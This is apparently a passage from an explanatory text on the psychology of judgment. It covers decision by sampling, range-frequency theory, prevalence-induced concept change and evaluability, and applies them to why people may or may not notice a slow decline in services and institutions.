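Range-frequency theory describes judgments but does not explain how people arrive at them. *Decision by sampling* (Stewart, Chater and Brown, 2006) proposes a simple mechanism in which people have no internal scale for the value of money, time or anything else. To judge her wage, a person recalls a few other wages and compares each with her own. The value of her wage is the share of recalled wages that are lower. If she recalls two people who earn less and three who earn more, its value is 2/5, or 0.4. This is Parducci's *F*, calculated from a sample of memories instead of a list in front of her.

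The theory can explain some familiar facts about money. Stewart and colleagues looked at a year of deposits into accounts at a large British bank and found many small sums and few large ones. A £1,000 deposit therefore outranks less than twice as many deposits as a £500 one, so it should feel less than twice as good. Small sums were even more common among withdrawals, since people receive a salary in one lump and spend it in many pieces. A withdrawal therefore ranks higher among withdrawals than a deposit of the same size ranks among deposits, which could produce loss aversion without any special sensitivity to losses.

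A theory that uses only rank should not need *R*, yet in experiments the highest and lowest values repeatedly matter. Brown and Matthews (2011), in *Decision by sampling and memory distinctiveness*, argue that uneven memory could make the range seem to matter even if people use only rank. Their example is a wage of 20 among 5, 10, 15, 20, 23, 24 and 25. Three wages are below it and three above, so its rank is 0.5. The three higher wages are so close together that a person may confuse them in memory. If each has only a 50% chance of coming to mind, the sample contains on average 1.5 higher wages and 3 lower ones. The rank then rises to 3/4.5, or 0.67, which is closer to the wage's position in the range, 0.75.

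Brown and Matthews then combined decision by sampling with a model of memory. The combined model fitted people's ratings of wages as well as range-frequency theory did, though it had more adjustable parameters. They then generated artificial ratings from it and fitted Parducci's formula to them. The fitted *w* was 0 when the simulated memories were easy to tell apart and 0.95 when they were easily confused, although the model never used the range. A high *w* is therefore weak evidence that people think about the range.

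### The dispute over salaries

Researchers have tested these theories on how people compare their salaries with their colleagues'. In 2021 Putnam-Farr and Morewedge argued that rank doesn't matter. They proposed that people compare their salary with the average and with either the highest salary, if they earn more than average, or the lowest, if they earn less. Wort and colleagues replied in 2022 that rank might still matter. They suggested that people use the average and the extremes to imagine a bell curve, then judge where they rank on it.

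Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023) designed the two experiments in *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* to separate six theories. In the first, 325 people recruited online read one of two lists of 22 salaries that equally good colleagues received for the same work. Both lists ran from $40,000 to $52,000, but a salary of $46,000 was ninth from the bottom in the first list and fourteenth in the second. People who judged salaries against the average would have liked $46,000 less in the second list, which had the higher average ($46,400 against $45,700), but participants liked it more.

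The second experiment kept the ranks of 13 salaries constant and changed only the extremes. In one list salaries ran from $26,000 to $52,000, which puts $46,000 at 77% of the way up the range. In another they ran from $40,000 to $70,000, which puts it at 20%. People were happiest with the 13 salaries in the first list and least happy with them in the second. Decision by sampling in its original form can't explain this difference.

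| Theory | What satisfaction with a salary depends on | Explains the effect of rank? | Explains the effect of the extremes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation level | Distance from the average | No | No |
| Correlation-regression | Distance from the average in standard deviations | No | Yes |
| Inferred distribution (Wort and colleagues) | Rank on an imagined bell curve | No | Yes |
| Ensemble (Putnam-Farr and Morewedge) | The average and the extreme on the same side of it | No | Partly |
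| Decision by sampling | Rank | Yes | No |
| Range-frequency | Rank and position in the range | Yes | Yes |

These results come from the people who responded to the list in the usual way. Birnbaum and Rouvere set aside the answers of 104 people in the first experiment and 107 of 607 in the second. In the first, 34 people gave every salary the lowest rating. Some wrote that nobody could live on so little, and others that they would be unhappy anywhere that paid equal workers different salaries. A fixed standard can evidently outweigh comparison with colleagues.

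It is also unclear whether the ratings reflect how people feel about the salaries. In Parducci's original version, the frequency principle is equivalent to a tendency to use each point on the rating scale equally often. Someone who does this will spread out her ratings where the salaries are crowded together, even if her feelings about each salary haven't changed. The effect of rank could therefore be scale recalibration. To rule that out, researchers need to test whether rank changes what people choose.

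### Does rank change what people choose?

In several studies, participants who had recently seen different sums of money made different choices between gambles, which seemed to support decision by sampling. But many of those studies changed the range of the sums along with their ranks. Others inferred people's values by fitting a computer model to their choices. Neil Stewart's research group later showed that such models can't recover the values reliably, and withdrew its earlier conclusion that this evidence supported the theory. Critics also pointed out that some experiments had tested the two groups of participants on different gambles. When Quentin André and Bart de Langhe examined only the gambles both groups had seen, they found no support for the theory. Lukasz Walasek and colleagues replied that the average choices in one study did fit it, and André and de Langhe answered that the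 pattern of choices within each group did not.

Forsgren, Frimanson and Juslin tried to avoid all of these problems in *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model* (*Management Science*). They announced their analysis in advance and used data from 728 online workers. Each worker first made 60 practice choices. One group saw mostly low sums and the other mostly high sums, over nearly the same range. Everyone then made the same six test choices, such as between a 60% chance of $4.00 and a 77% chance of $3.20. If the model is right, the larger prize should rank higher after mostly low sums, and people should take the risk more often.

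People chose the riskier option 45.2% of the time after low sums and 44.2% after high sums. The data were about 12 times as likely under statistical models without an effect of practice as under models with one. The strength of people's preferences showed no effect of practice either. Forsgren and colleagues conclude that the results for this kind of choice falsify the theory, if independent laboratories can replicate them.

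A reviewer suggested that the effect might have lasted for only the first test choice, because the sums in that choice replaced the practice sums in memory. The researchers couldn't check this because they hadn't recorded the order of the test choices, but they answered that such a short-lived effect would rarely matter in everyday life. They also acknowledged that people might draw their samples only from long-term memory, in which case ten minutes of practice would change nothing. This second possibility matters more for slow decline, because the relevant memories cover years. Rank and range predict ratings well, but the evidence that rank changes choices is poor.

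### Why a steady decline should be obvious

If the bus service falls steadily from 100 and the passenger remembers every year accurately, this year is always the worst she has known. Its rank is the lowest, so *F* is 0, and it is at the bottom of the range, so *R* is also 0. The judgment is as bad as it can be at any rate of decline, whether the service loses 10 points a year or a tenth of a point.

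If the standard is a moving average, by contrast, a slow decline leaves this year only slightly below it, so the passenger objects only slightly. Rank does not depend on the size of the gap, and the range shrinks to match even a small change in the service. Rank and range models therefore predict the reverse of the boiling frog story. If the service had dropped overnight to 60 and then fluctuated around that level, an ordinary year would rank in the middle once she remembered only the years since the drop. In a continuing slow decline, no year would rank that high.

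This prediction is absurd if taken literally. Nobody thinks a service that has slipped from 100 to 99 is as bad as it could be, probably because people also consider states they have never experienced. Smith and colleagues found that their students judged events as if the range extended beyond the values on the page, especially when the events were their own. If the passenger can imagine a service that scores 0, *R* is 0.99 after a fall of 1 point and 0.60 after a fall of 40. With *F* still at 0, her judgment is about 0.50 after the smaller fall and 0.30 after the larger one. It now depends on how far the service has fallen, but still not on how fast.

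The speed of the decline matters only if she makes mistakes about which years were better. Remembering only a few years wouldn't cause such mistakes, because every year she might recall really was better than this one. The next table shows the average *F* she would give the current year if her impression of each year, including this one, had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If nothing had changed, the average would be 0.5.

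| Earlier years she compares with | Service loses 1 point a year | Service loses 5 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| The last 2 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| The last 5 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| The last 20 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

When the decline is 1 point a year, this year seems worse than last year only 56% of the time, which is little better than a coin toss. It almost always seems worse than 20 years ago. Forgetting the early years therefore helps to hide the decline, because it leaves her with only the years that are hardest to tell apart. She can then miss a slow decline, though not a fast one. If her impressions were accurate, forgetting wouldn't have this effect, since this year would still be the worst she remembered. She might also remember a much worse year from before the decline, such as one with a long strike, in which case this year wouldn't rank as the worst.

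People may be influenced by good years that they can't recall. Mason, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *The role of episodic memory sampling in evaluation*, showed participants sequences of numbers, asked them to recall as many as they could, and asked what they would pay for another draw. Participants' offers reflected information beyond the numbers they recalled. This laboratory task can't show whether such an influence lasts for decades, but someone who has forgotten the details of a better service may still sense that it was better.

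### Declining along with everyone else

A passenger might instead compare her town's buses with those of other towns. If every service loses the same number of points a year, her town keeps its rank and its position in the range, and *J* never changes. She could remember everything perfectly and still give the same rating each year, because she is comparing her town only with other towns in the same year.

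People seem to judge institutions this way. Brown and colleagues (2015), in *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?*, asked students what they thought happened at other universities. Their beliefs varied widely, and their satisfaction depended on where they believed their own experience ranked. In a further study, the same kind of comparison predicted whether students intended to complain. So a student could be content with slow feedback because they wrongly think it takes even longer elsewhere.

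Income shows a similar pattern. In *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown analysed survey data from more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. In 80% of the countries, well-being was more closely related to a person's income rank within the country than to the income itself. These are correlations between people, so they don't show that a population would be indifferent if all its incomes fell together; people who kept their rank might still notice that they could no longer pay the rent.

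Ageing is a slow change that people share with everyone their own age. In a 1963 study that Birnbaum and Rouvere describe, Rethlingshafer and Hinckley asked people at what age an adult is neither young nor old. The average answer was 36 among children of about 10, 41 among college students, and 49 among people in their seventies. The answers rose by 13 years between groups about 60 years apart in age, so the oldest people still put the midpoint far below their own age.

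## How the definition of a problem shifts with its frequency

Many judgments about social problems are yes or no rather than ratings on a scale. A police officer decides whether a shove was an assault, and an ethics committee decides whether to allow an experiment. If the worst cases of a problem became rare, people might start to count milder ones as part of it, as Parducci's work on lists of misdeeds suggested. Psychologists call this widening prevalence-induced concept change. Someone whose definition widens this way can believe a problem is as common as ever when it has shrunk.

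### Dots, faces and research proposals

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested whether people's definition of a thing shifts with its frequency, in seven experiments with Harvard students. In the first, each student saw 1,000 dots for half a second each, in colours from very purple to very blue, and pressed a key to say whether each dot was blue. For one group, half of the dots always came from the blue half of the spectrum. For the other, the share was 50% for the first 200 dots, fell to 40, 28 and 16% over the next 150, and then stayed at 6%. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's answers had hardly changed.

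| Study | Students analysed | What changed | Coefficient (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dots | 21 | Blue dots fell from 50% to 6% | 12.5 (8.9 to 16.1) |
| 2. Dots, with a warning | 39 | Same | 21.7 (17.8 to 25.8) |
| 3. Dots, no special instruction | 91 in all of study 3 | Same | 22.0 (18.4 to 25.5) |
| 3. Dots, told to be consistent | | Same | 27.8 (23.7 to 31.9) |
| 3. Dots, told to be consistent and offered a prize | | Same | 15.3 (12.1 to 18.4) |
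| 4. Dots, gradual fall | 37 in all of study 4 | Same | 15.9 (11.6 to 20.4) |
| 4. Dots, abrupt fall | | From 50% to 6% at once | 15.3 (11.0 to 19.5) |
| 5. Dots, rising | 22 | Blue dots rose from 6% to 50% | −8.1 (−12.3 to −4.1) |
| 6. Faces | 48 | Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | 4.8 (3.1 to 6.5) |
| 7. Research proposals | 84 | Unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4% | 5.1 (3.1 to 7.1) |

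The coefficients measure how much the link between a dot's colour and the students' answers changed during the session, comparing each group with one for which nothing changed. Zero would mean no difference between the groups. The coefficients are not standardised effect sizes and don't show how far the boundary moved, so they are a poor guide to whether the effect was larger for dots or for faces.

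In the second study, students were told explicitly that blue dots would become less common, and their definition of blue widened anyway. In the third, some students also heard that the five most consistent participants would each win $10. The coefficient was about 30% smaller for them than for students with no special instruction. Oddly, it was larger than usual for students who were told to be consistent but offered no prize. Ten dollars is a weak incentive, so the experiment doesn't show what people could do if accuracy mattered a lot to them.

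The fourth study matters most for the boiling frog story because it compared a gradual fall with an abrupt one. The two coefficients differed by only 0.7 (95% interval −4.0 to 5.3), but with about 12 students in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The gradual fall lasted only 150 dots, and the researchers measured the result after both groups had seen at least 250 more dots at the low rate. The experiment therefore suggests that the definition ends up about the same whether the fall is gradual or abrupt, but it can't show what happens while a slow change is still under way.

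In the last two studies, students made judgments that matter more than those about colour. They decided whether computer-generated faces were threatening, and whether an ethics committee should allow experiments on adult volunteers. An earlier group of 361 Americans had rated the proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would cause itching. Students rejected ambiguous proposals more often once clearly unethical ones had become rare.

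Levari and colleagues consider some of these shifts reasonable. A shopper should start to count speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a police officer shouldn't start to count jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. They suggest that people who work to reduce a social problem may fail to recognise their success, and that this may be one reason most people think the world is getting worse. The experiments make that plausible, but each lasted one session, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether a problem had grown or shrunk.

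### Why the boundary moves

The students lowered their criterion, meaning they needed less blueness before they would call a dot "blue". Levari and colleagues couldn't calculate sensitivity or criterion in the usual way, because there is no correct answer to whether a purplish-blue dot is blue.

In 2022 Levari proposed that range-frequency theory, in which people judge an item by its rank among the others and its position in the range, explains the shift. Suppose each dot has a position from 0 (very purple) to 1 (very blue), and a student calls a dot blue when the average of its rank and position is above 0.5. While all positions are equally common, her boundary is at 0.5. Once only 6% of dots come from the blue half, a dot at 0.35 outranks about 65% of the dots she sees. The average of 0.35 and 0.65 is 0.5, so her boundary has moved to about 0.35. The true share of blue dots has fallen from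 50% to 6%, but the share she calls blue has fallen only from 50% to about 35%. If she used rank alone, she would still call half of the dots blue, however rare blue dots became.

*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) describes Levari's test of this idea. He made the rare category rarer while extending its range, so that ambiguous cases kept their relative position. The effect shrank or disappeared, as the theory predicts.

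The shift could still be scale recalibration, if students tended to press each key about half the time. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, offers some evidence against this. Its two experiments replicated the colour effect. In a separate task, people judged how similar colours were without categorising them. Those judgments also depended on whether 50% or 90% of the colours came from one category, so something besides the choice of key had changed. The abstract also reports that a rival theory, in which people adjust their criterion as they go along, predicted the size and timing of the colour effect as well as range-frequency theory did.

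### Rare targets that people miss

Research on visual search has found the opposite effect. When people look for a gun in a scanned bag or a tumour in an X-ray, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People's criterion for reporting a target was 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare than when they appeared in about half of trials (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1). Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. In some experiments, the miss rate rose from 10% to between 30 and 40%. The average change in criterion may be too high, because small studies reported larger effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

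A stricter criterion can be sensible. Suppose a screener with a sensitivity of 2.5 checks 1,000 bags, of which 20 contain a weapon. With a neutral criterion, she misses about 2 weapons and wrongly stops 104 bags. If she raises her criterion to 0.8, she misses 6 or 7 weapons and wrongly stops 20 bags. She makes a quarter as many errors, though more of them are missed weapons.

Feedback is the best candidate for explaining why rarity makes people stricter in some studies and more lenient in others. A person who usually answers "no" and learns that she was right can infer that targets are rare, so she becomes stricter. Without feedback, she may wonder whether she is saying "no" too often, and relax her standard. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested this with the kind of dots Levari had used. When blue dots became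 rare, people who received no feedback called more of the ambiguous dots blue, while people who received feedback after every answer called fewer of them blue. The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues supports this explanation, since rarity made people's criterion stricter in studies with feedback on every trial than in studies without it.

However, removing feedback doesn't always produce an equal shift in the opposite direction. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to pick out blast cells, which can be a sign of leukaemia, from images of blood. When the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became stricter with feedback, though the professionals less so. Without feedback, neither group changed its criterion significantly. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block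 of trials influences the next*, had 803 people judge whether images of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. People were more willing to report a melanoma without feedback than with it, but the widening at low prevalence was weak.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that missing rare targets is a more robust effect than widening the category, and that widening is most reliable when the category has no clear boundary, as with "blue" or "unethical". If this pattern holds outside the laboratory, people's idea of what counts as disrespect should shift more easily than their idea of burglary. Of three studies in which people matched photographs of faces without feedback, one found a shift towards reporting more mismatches, one found a small shift in that direction, and one found no shift.

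Knowing how common a target is can have the same effect as feedback. In an earlier blood-cell study, Trueblood and colleagues told people the exact share of blast cells before each block. When blast cells were rare, people became stricter about what they counted as one, even though they got no feedback on their answers. Levari's warning that "blue dots are going to become less common" had no such effect, perhaps because it gave no number and "blue" has no agreed boundary.

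*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) examined people who label data for AI systems that detect rare events. Misses fell and false alarms rose as targets became more common. Combining several people's judgments usually reduced both kinds of error, but not in one experiment when targets made up 10% of the cases. The average person there missed 51% of the targets, and when each person is more likely than not to miss a target, a majority vote will usually miss it too.

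### Other concepts and other people

*‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024) used the same design as the research-proposal study. In Germany, 138 students judged whether 240 short descriptions, such as having few social contacts and tending to withdraw, were part of a mental illness. Students who saw clear cases become rare grew more willing to say yes than students for whom the frequency stayed the same. The odds ratio was 1.66, roughly the difference between saying yes to a borderline description 50% and 62% of the time. The evidence is thin (*p* = 0.02), and the researchers estimate that an experiment of this size would detect an effect as large as theirs only about two times in three.

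In 2022 Sean Devine and colleagues reported that 419 young women became more likely to call ambiguous bodies overweight as thin bodies became more common in a series of computer-generated images. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that replicates published psychology experiments, repeated the study in 2024 with 201 women and found no significant effect. The coefficient was 0.5 (95% interval −0.4 to 1.4), compared with 3.9 (3.1 to 4.6) in the original.

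Clearer Thinking attributes the failure mainly to an insensitive design. Judgments were easiest to influence for bodies with a body mass index between about 23 and 32, but the experiment counted all of those as overweight, the category that became rare. If the computer drew evenly from that category, each woman in the changing group saw only four or five such bodies in her last 450 images. The original study had the same weakness and still found a large effect. The two studies' intervals don't overlap, so a lack of statistical power can't fully explain the difference.

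Age also seems to matter. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* raised the question of whether older people's concepts shift in the same way. In a 2023 article, Devine and colleagues reported that older adults' definitions shifted less than younger adults', for both colours and ethical judgments, and attributed this to older adults answering more cautiously. Most of the evidence for the effect comes from students, so it may overstate how far a whole population's definitions would shift.

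Albrecht and Spektor doubt that the effect is a general feature of how people categorise. One of their arguments rests on a simulation in which they trained a small neural network on a sequence where one category became rare. The network then missed 39% of the items in the rare category and almost never put other items in it, so it was biased in the opposite direction from Levari's students. But its training rewarded correct labels, which favours the common category, so the result is weak evidence about people who never learn the correct answer.

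They also argue that the effect appears when people judge women's bodies but not men's. The research they cite is less clear-cut. Devine and colleagues reported in 2024 that young men's judgments of body size shifted when muscular bodies became more common, but not when thin ones did. That suggests the effect depends on which attribute people care about. The simplest reading of all these studies is that the effect is real for vague categories without feedback, and that its size varies a good deal with the material.

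### When harms become common

If categories widen when harms become rare, they might narrow when harms become common. People would then stop counting milder cases as harm, and an increase in harm would look smaller than it was. In the range-frequency example, suppose that blue dots rise more than eightfold, from 6% to 50%. The student's boundary moves back from 0.35 to 0.5, so the share she calls blue rises by less than half, from 35% to 50%.

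| | No feedback | Feedback after every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm becomes rarer | People count more borderline cases. Studies of colours, faces, research proposals and mental illness found this; results for medical images and face matching were weak or mixed. | People miss more real cases. Dozens of search experiments found this. |
| Harm becomes more common | People count fewer borderline cases. Levari and colleagues found this with dots. | People miss fewer real cases and raise more false alarms. This follows from the same search experiments. |

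The evidence for over-detection is much stronger than the evidence for normalisation. Levari's fifth study is the only one of the seven in which the category people were looking for became more common, and its 22 participants judged colours. Speerforck and colleagues list this direction among the things that mental illness researchers still need to test.

When blue dots become rare, dots that are not blue become common, and the category "not blue" narrows. Every experiment with two categories therefore arguably tests both directions at once, which would make normalisation the same process with the labels exchanged. But people may not treat the labels alike. A student who is looking for threats has a reason to keep her definition of a threat broad, since missing one could be dangerous, and she might resist narrowing it even if she readily widens it. Experiments that made threatening faces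 more common would test this.

Most people who live through a decline get little of the feedback that search experiments provide. Nobody tells a hospital patient whether the rudeness he met last week counted as bad care. Without that feedback, his definition of bad care is more likely to narrow. But if he reads in a newspaper that complaints have doubled, he learns something about how common bad care is, and the blood-cell results suggest that such knowledge can widen people's criterion instead.

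### Gradual acceptance of misconduct

People often cite normalisation to explain corporate scandals in which small breaches of the rules grew into large ones while colleagues looked on. Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman (2009) ran the best-known experiments on whether people overlook others' misconduct when it worsens gradually. Harvard later found that Gino had committed research misconduct in other studies and revoked her tenure in 2025; she denies the misconduct. The 2009 paper was not among those studies, but its results need independent confirmation before they can count as evidence here.

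Independent experiments have mostly tested whether people themselves behave worse when temptation grows in steps, which is a different question, and their results conflict. In 2015, David Welsh and colleagues reported that people were more likely to commit a serious breach after a series of gradually larger ones, partly because they found ways to justify each step. But in four bribery experiments published in 2017, Nils Köbis and colleagues found that severe corruption was more likely when the opportunity came abruptly than when participants had first engaged in a milder form.

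The evidence on observers is also divided. Geiser, Silver and Small found that a worse act stands out after a lesser one, which suggests that seeing lesser acts does not make observers more lenient. But Daniel Effron reported in 2022 that people judged a wrongdoing less harshly after reading the same description of it several times. Repetition may therefore soften judgments of a familiar offence even if a new, worse one still stands out.

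Neither result shows what happens when misconduct slowly becomes more common. A direct test could use the research proposals from Levari's study. One group of reviewers would see the share of unethical proposals rise gradually from 4% to 33%, and another would see it jump. If gradual erosion occurs, the first group should end up approving more of the ambiguous proposals than the second. In the dot experiments, the speed of the change didn't matter, which gives some reason to expect no difference.

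## Attributes that are hard to judge on their own

A reviewer who can't decide whether a research proposal is unethical may find it easier to judge when comparing it with another proposal. Comparison helps with numbers too. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary of music, but anyone can see that 20,000 is more.

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, showed that comparing options can reverse people's preferences. He asked 116 students in Chicago to imagine they were music students planning to spend $10 to $50 on a second-hand dictionary. Some saw only one of the two dictionaries in the table, and others saw both.

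| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Condition | Like new | Torn cover, otherwise like new |
| Average offer from students who saw it alone | $24 | $20 |
| Average offer from students who saw both | $19 | $27 |

A student who saw only dictionary B knew that a torn cover was a defect but not whether 20,000 entries was good, so the cover largely determined her offer. Students who saw both dictionaries could see that B had twice as many entries, and they cared more about that than about the cover. Hsee explains this by evaluability, which is how easily a person can tell whether a value is good or bad when she sees it alone. The $4 difference between the dictionaries seen alone could have been chance (*p* = 0.1), but the reversal in preference was very unlikely to be (*p* < 0.001).

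In another experiment, Hsee made a reversal appear or disappear by varying what students knew about distortion ratings. He asked 202 students what they would pay for a CD player. One model held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. All the students knew that less distortion meant better sound, but only some learned that most models on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%.

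| What students knew about distortion | How they saw the players | 5 discs, 0.003% | 20 discs, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | Together | $228 | $204 |
| Lower is better | Alone | $212 | $256 |
| Lower is better, and the market range | Together | $222 | $186 |
| Lower is better, and the market range | Alone | $222 | $177 |

Students who saw the 20-disc player alone offered $79 less on average if they knew that its distortion was close to the worst on the market. Knowing this let them judge the distortion figure without seeing another player. The result counts against the idea that people simply focus more on the most important attribute when they compare products, because knowing the range of distortion shouldn't change how much sound quality matters to them.

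People can find an attribute hard to evaluate even when they know its exact value. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the example of a traveller who knows what $50 is worth but not whether it is a good price for a hotel room in an unfamiliar country. Similarly, someone who reads that a court now takes 14 months to hear a case may not know whether that is slow.

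### Which part of the effect replicates

Hsee also asked students what salary they would offer a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the relevant language but had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 to the more experienced programmer and $32,700 to the one with better grades. Students who saw both offered $33,200 and $31,200, respectively.

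Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, repeated this study as part of a survey of 896 Americans. As in the original study, people who saw only one candidate offered more if that candidate had better grades, by 0.47 standard deviations. People who saw both made nearly equal offers. Seeing both candidates therefore removed the preference for better grades but did not reverse it.

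In Hsee (1998), people who saw only one serving of ice cream valued 7 ounces in an overfilled cup more than 8 ounces in an underfilled one. When people saw both servings, they preferred the larger amount. The SIPS conference abstract *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025) describes a replication of three of Hsee's studies with 403 people. In all three, people who judged only one option again valued the lesser one more, by 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in the originals. The preference for the better option when people saw both was less reliable.

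People who judge something on its own rely on whatever is easy to judge. This finding is well replicated, and it is more relevant to slow decline than the less certain claim that showing people a comparison will change their minds.

Comparison can also mislead. In 2004 Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued that people who compare two outcomes overestimate how differently they would feel about living with each. *Distinction Bias*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one replication with mixed results. People who compared selling 80 copies of a book with selling 160 did overestimate the difference in happiness. A resident who compares photographs of her street from 2005 and today may therefore correctly conclude that it has got worse but exaggerate how much this affects her daily life.

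### Three conditions for judging a value

Hsee and Zhang developed these ideas into general evaluability theory in 2010. The theory aims to predict value sensitivity, which is how much a person's judgment changes when the value changes. In *Joint evaluation versus single evaluation*, Lu and Hsee (2018) say this sensitivity depends on whether people see the value alone or beside others, what they know about the attribute, and whether their scale for it is inborn or learned. One favourable condition can be enough to make people sensitive to a value. For example, the students who knew the range of distortion could judge a player they saw alone.

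Hsee and colleagues tested how partial knowledge affects people's judgments. They asked 294 students to rate a fictional applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on her score on an exam the students had never heard of. Each student saw only one score.

| What students knew about the exam | Score 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
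| The average is 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| The worst is 1,100 and the best is 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Students who knew only the average mostly distinguished scores above it from scores below it. If patients judge hospital waits this way, a slow increase could change their opinion fairly suddenly. Suppose the wait lengthens from 40 to 64 days over five years, and patients know only that the national average is 50. They would judge waits of 40 and 46 days to be about equally good, and waits of 54 and 64 days about equally bad. Their judgment would change mostly in the year or two when the wait passed 50 days.

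### Warmth and diamonds

An inborn scale should let people judge a value without comparison or special knowledge. In *Hedonomics*, Tu and Hsee (2018) suggest that people have such scales for warmth, sleep, high-calorie food and social acceptance, because these preferences formed early in human evolution. Preferences for real diamonds over synthetic ones, or for expensive handbags, are learned and depend on what other people have. Tu and Hsee regard the difference between inborn and learned preferences as a matter of degree.

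*What size diamond ring provides the most happiness?* (2012) describes a laboratory experiment in which people with larger diamonds than others in their group predicted greater happiness. But a group whose diamonds were all larger was no happier on average than a group with smaller ones.

In 2009, Hsee and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory. They telephoned residents of 31 Chinese cities in winter and asked how warm their rooms were, what their jewellery was worth, and how happy they were with each. They assumed people mostly compare themselves with others in their own city.

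| | Within a city | Between cities |
|---|---|---|
| Room temperature | People with warmer rooms were happier with the temperature | People in cities with warmer rooms were happier with the temperature |
| Value of jewellery | People with more valuable jewellery were happier with it | People in cities with more valuable jewellery were no happier with it |

The difference between cities is the most relevant to slow decline. Northern Chinese cities have had public central heating for decades, and most southern ones have not. Many people with cold rooms, and their neighbours, had therefore probably lived with the cold for years. These people were still less happy with the temperature, so familiarity and comparison with neighbours had not made the cold acceptable to them.

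The jewellery result is harder to interpret. It could reflect scale recalibration, if people rated their happiness by local standards. The study also covered only 31 cities, so it could have missed a modest difference.

If the theory is right, temperature is a poor choice for a story about people who accept a slow decline, because an inborn scale should make painful heat or cold unpleasant however slowly it arrives. That scale wouldn't have helped Heinzmann notice the mercury slowly warming around his fingers, however.

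### One year at a time

People who live through a slow decline usually judge the present alone, because the earlier state no longer exists. They may remember it, and Hsee and colleagues acknowledge that people who judge options one after another can compare them from memory. But *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* notes that experiments have repeatedly found reversals even when each person judges options one at a time. Those people had seen the previous option recently, so comparing from memory was easier for them than for a resident who has to remember her street as it was ten years ago.

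People may not realise how little they can tell from one case. In *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, donors rated how much charitable projects needed money. Donors who saw the projects together gave the one furthest from its fundraising goal 5.92 and the one closest to its goal 4.70. Among donors who judged projects separately, the ratings were 5.84 and 5.59, a difference that could have been due to chance. Yet donors who saw the furthest project alone found its need just as easy to judge as did donors who could compare it with the others.

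People can easily judge a decline, even on its own, if they see its direction. In an unpublished 1993 study, Hsee described two jobs, one with higher pay that fell over four years and one with lower pay that rose. People who saw both jobs slightly preferred the one with higher pay, but people who saw only one job liked the rising salary more, probably because they couldn't tell whether the amounts were good but knew that a falling salary is bad. These participants learned the direction of the change from the description.

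Elections give voters a comparison, but often not the relevant one. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* points out that people judge a president on his own once he is in office. At the next election they compare him with a rival candidate, which doesn't show them how the courts or the civil service have changed since he took over.

### Autonomy, privacy and institutions

The table applies the three conditions to goods that people can't see or weigh. The entries for these goods are inferences from the theory, not experimental results.

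| | Can people compare it with the earlier state? | Do they know what is usual, best and worst? | Do they have an inborn scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth at home | Only from memory | Yes, from other rooms and seasons | Yes |
| Personal autonomy | Only from memory | Roughly, from the people around them | Disputed |
| Privacy | Rarely, because most data collection is invisible | Few know how much data companies usually hold | Perhaps for being stared at, but not for stored data |
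| Institutional quality | Yes, if they consult old records | Mostly specialists do | Perhaps for unfair treatment, but not for a court's independence |

Privacy is the hardest to judge on all three counts. Suppose a company holds 300 facts about a customer and later holds 3,000. She never saw the earlier file, doesn't know what other companies hold, and feels nothing when the file grows. If the figure of 3,000 doesn't bother her, that may be because she can't tell whether it is a lot, so her indifference is weak evidence that she doesn't value privacy. *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions* (2024) makes the more general point that people may give little weight to something hard to evaluate even if they care about it a great deal.

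People are likely to judge an institution's unequal treatment much more easily than a decline that affects everyone. Hsee and colleagues describe a study in which people considered ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour. When they saw the settlements one at a time, 71% rated $500 for each side as more acceptable than $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour. When they saw the two together, 75% preferred the settlement that gave them $600. They could judge unequal treatment without seeing another settlement, but not whether $600 was a good amount. Similarly, a citizen can easily object when a court favours her opponent. If the court gets slower for everyone, she knows only how many months her case took, which is hard to judge without a comparison.

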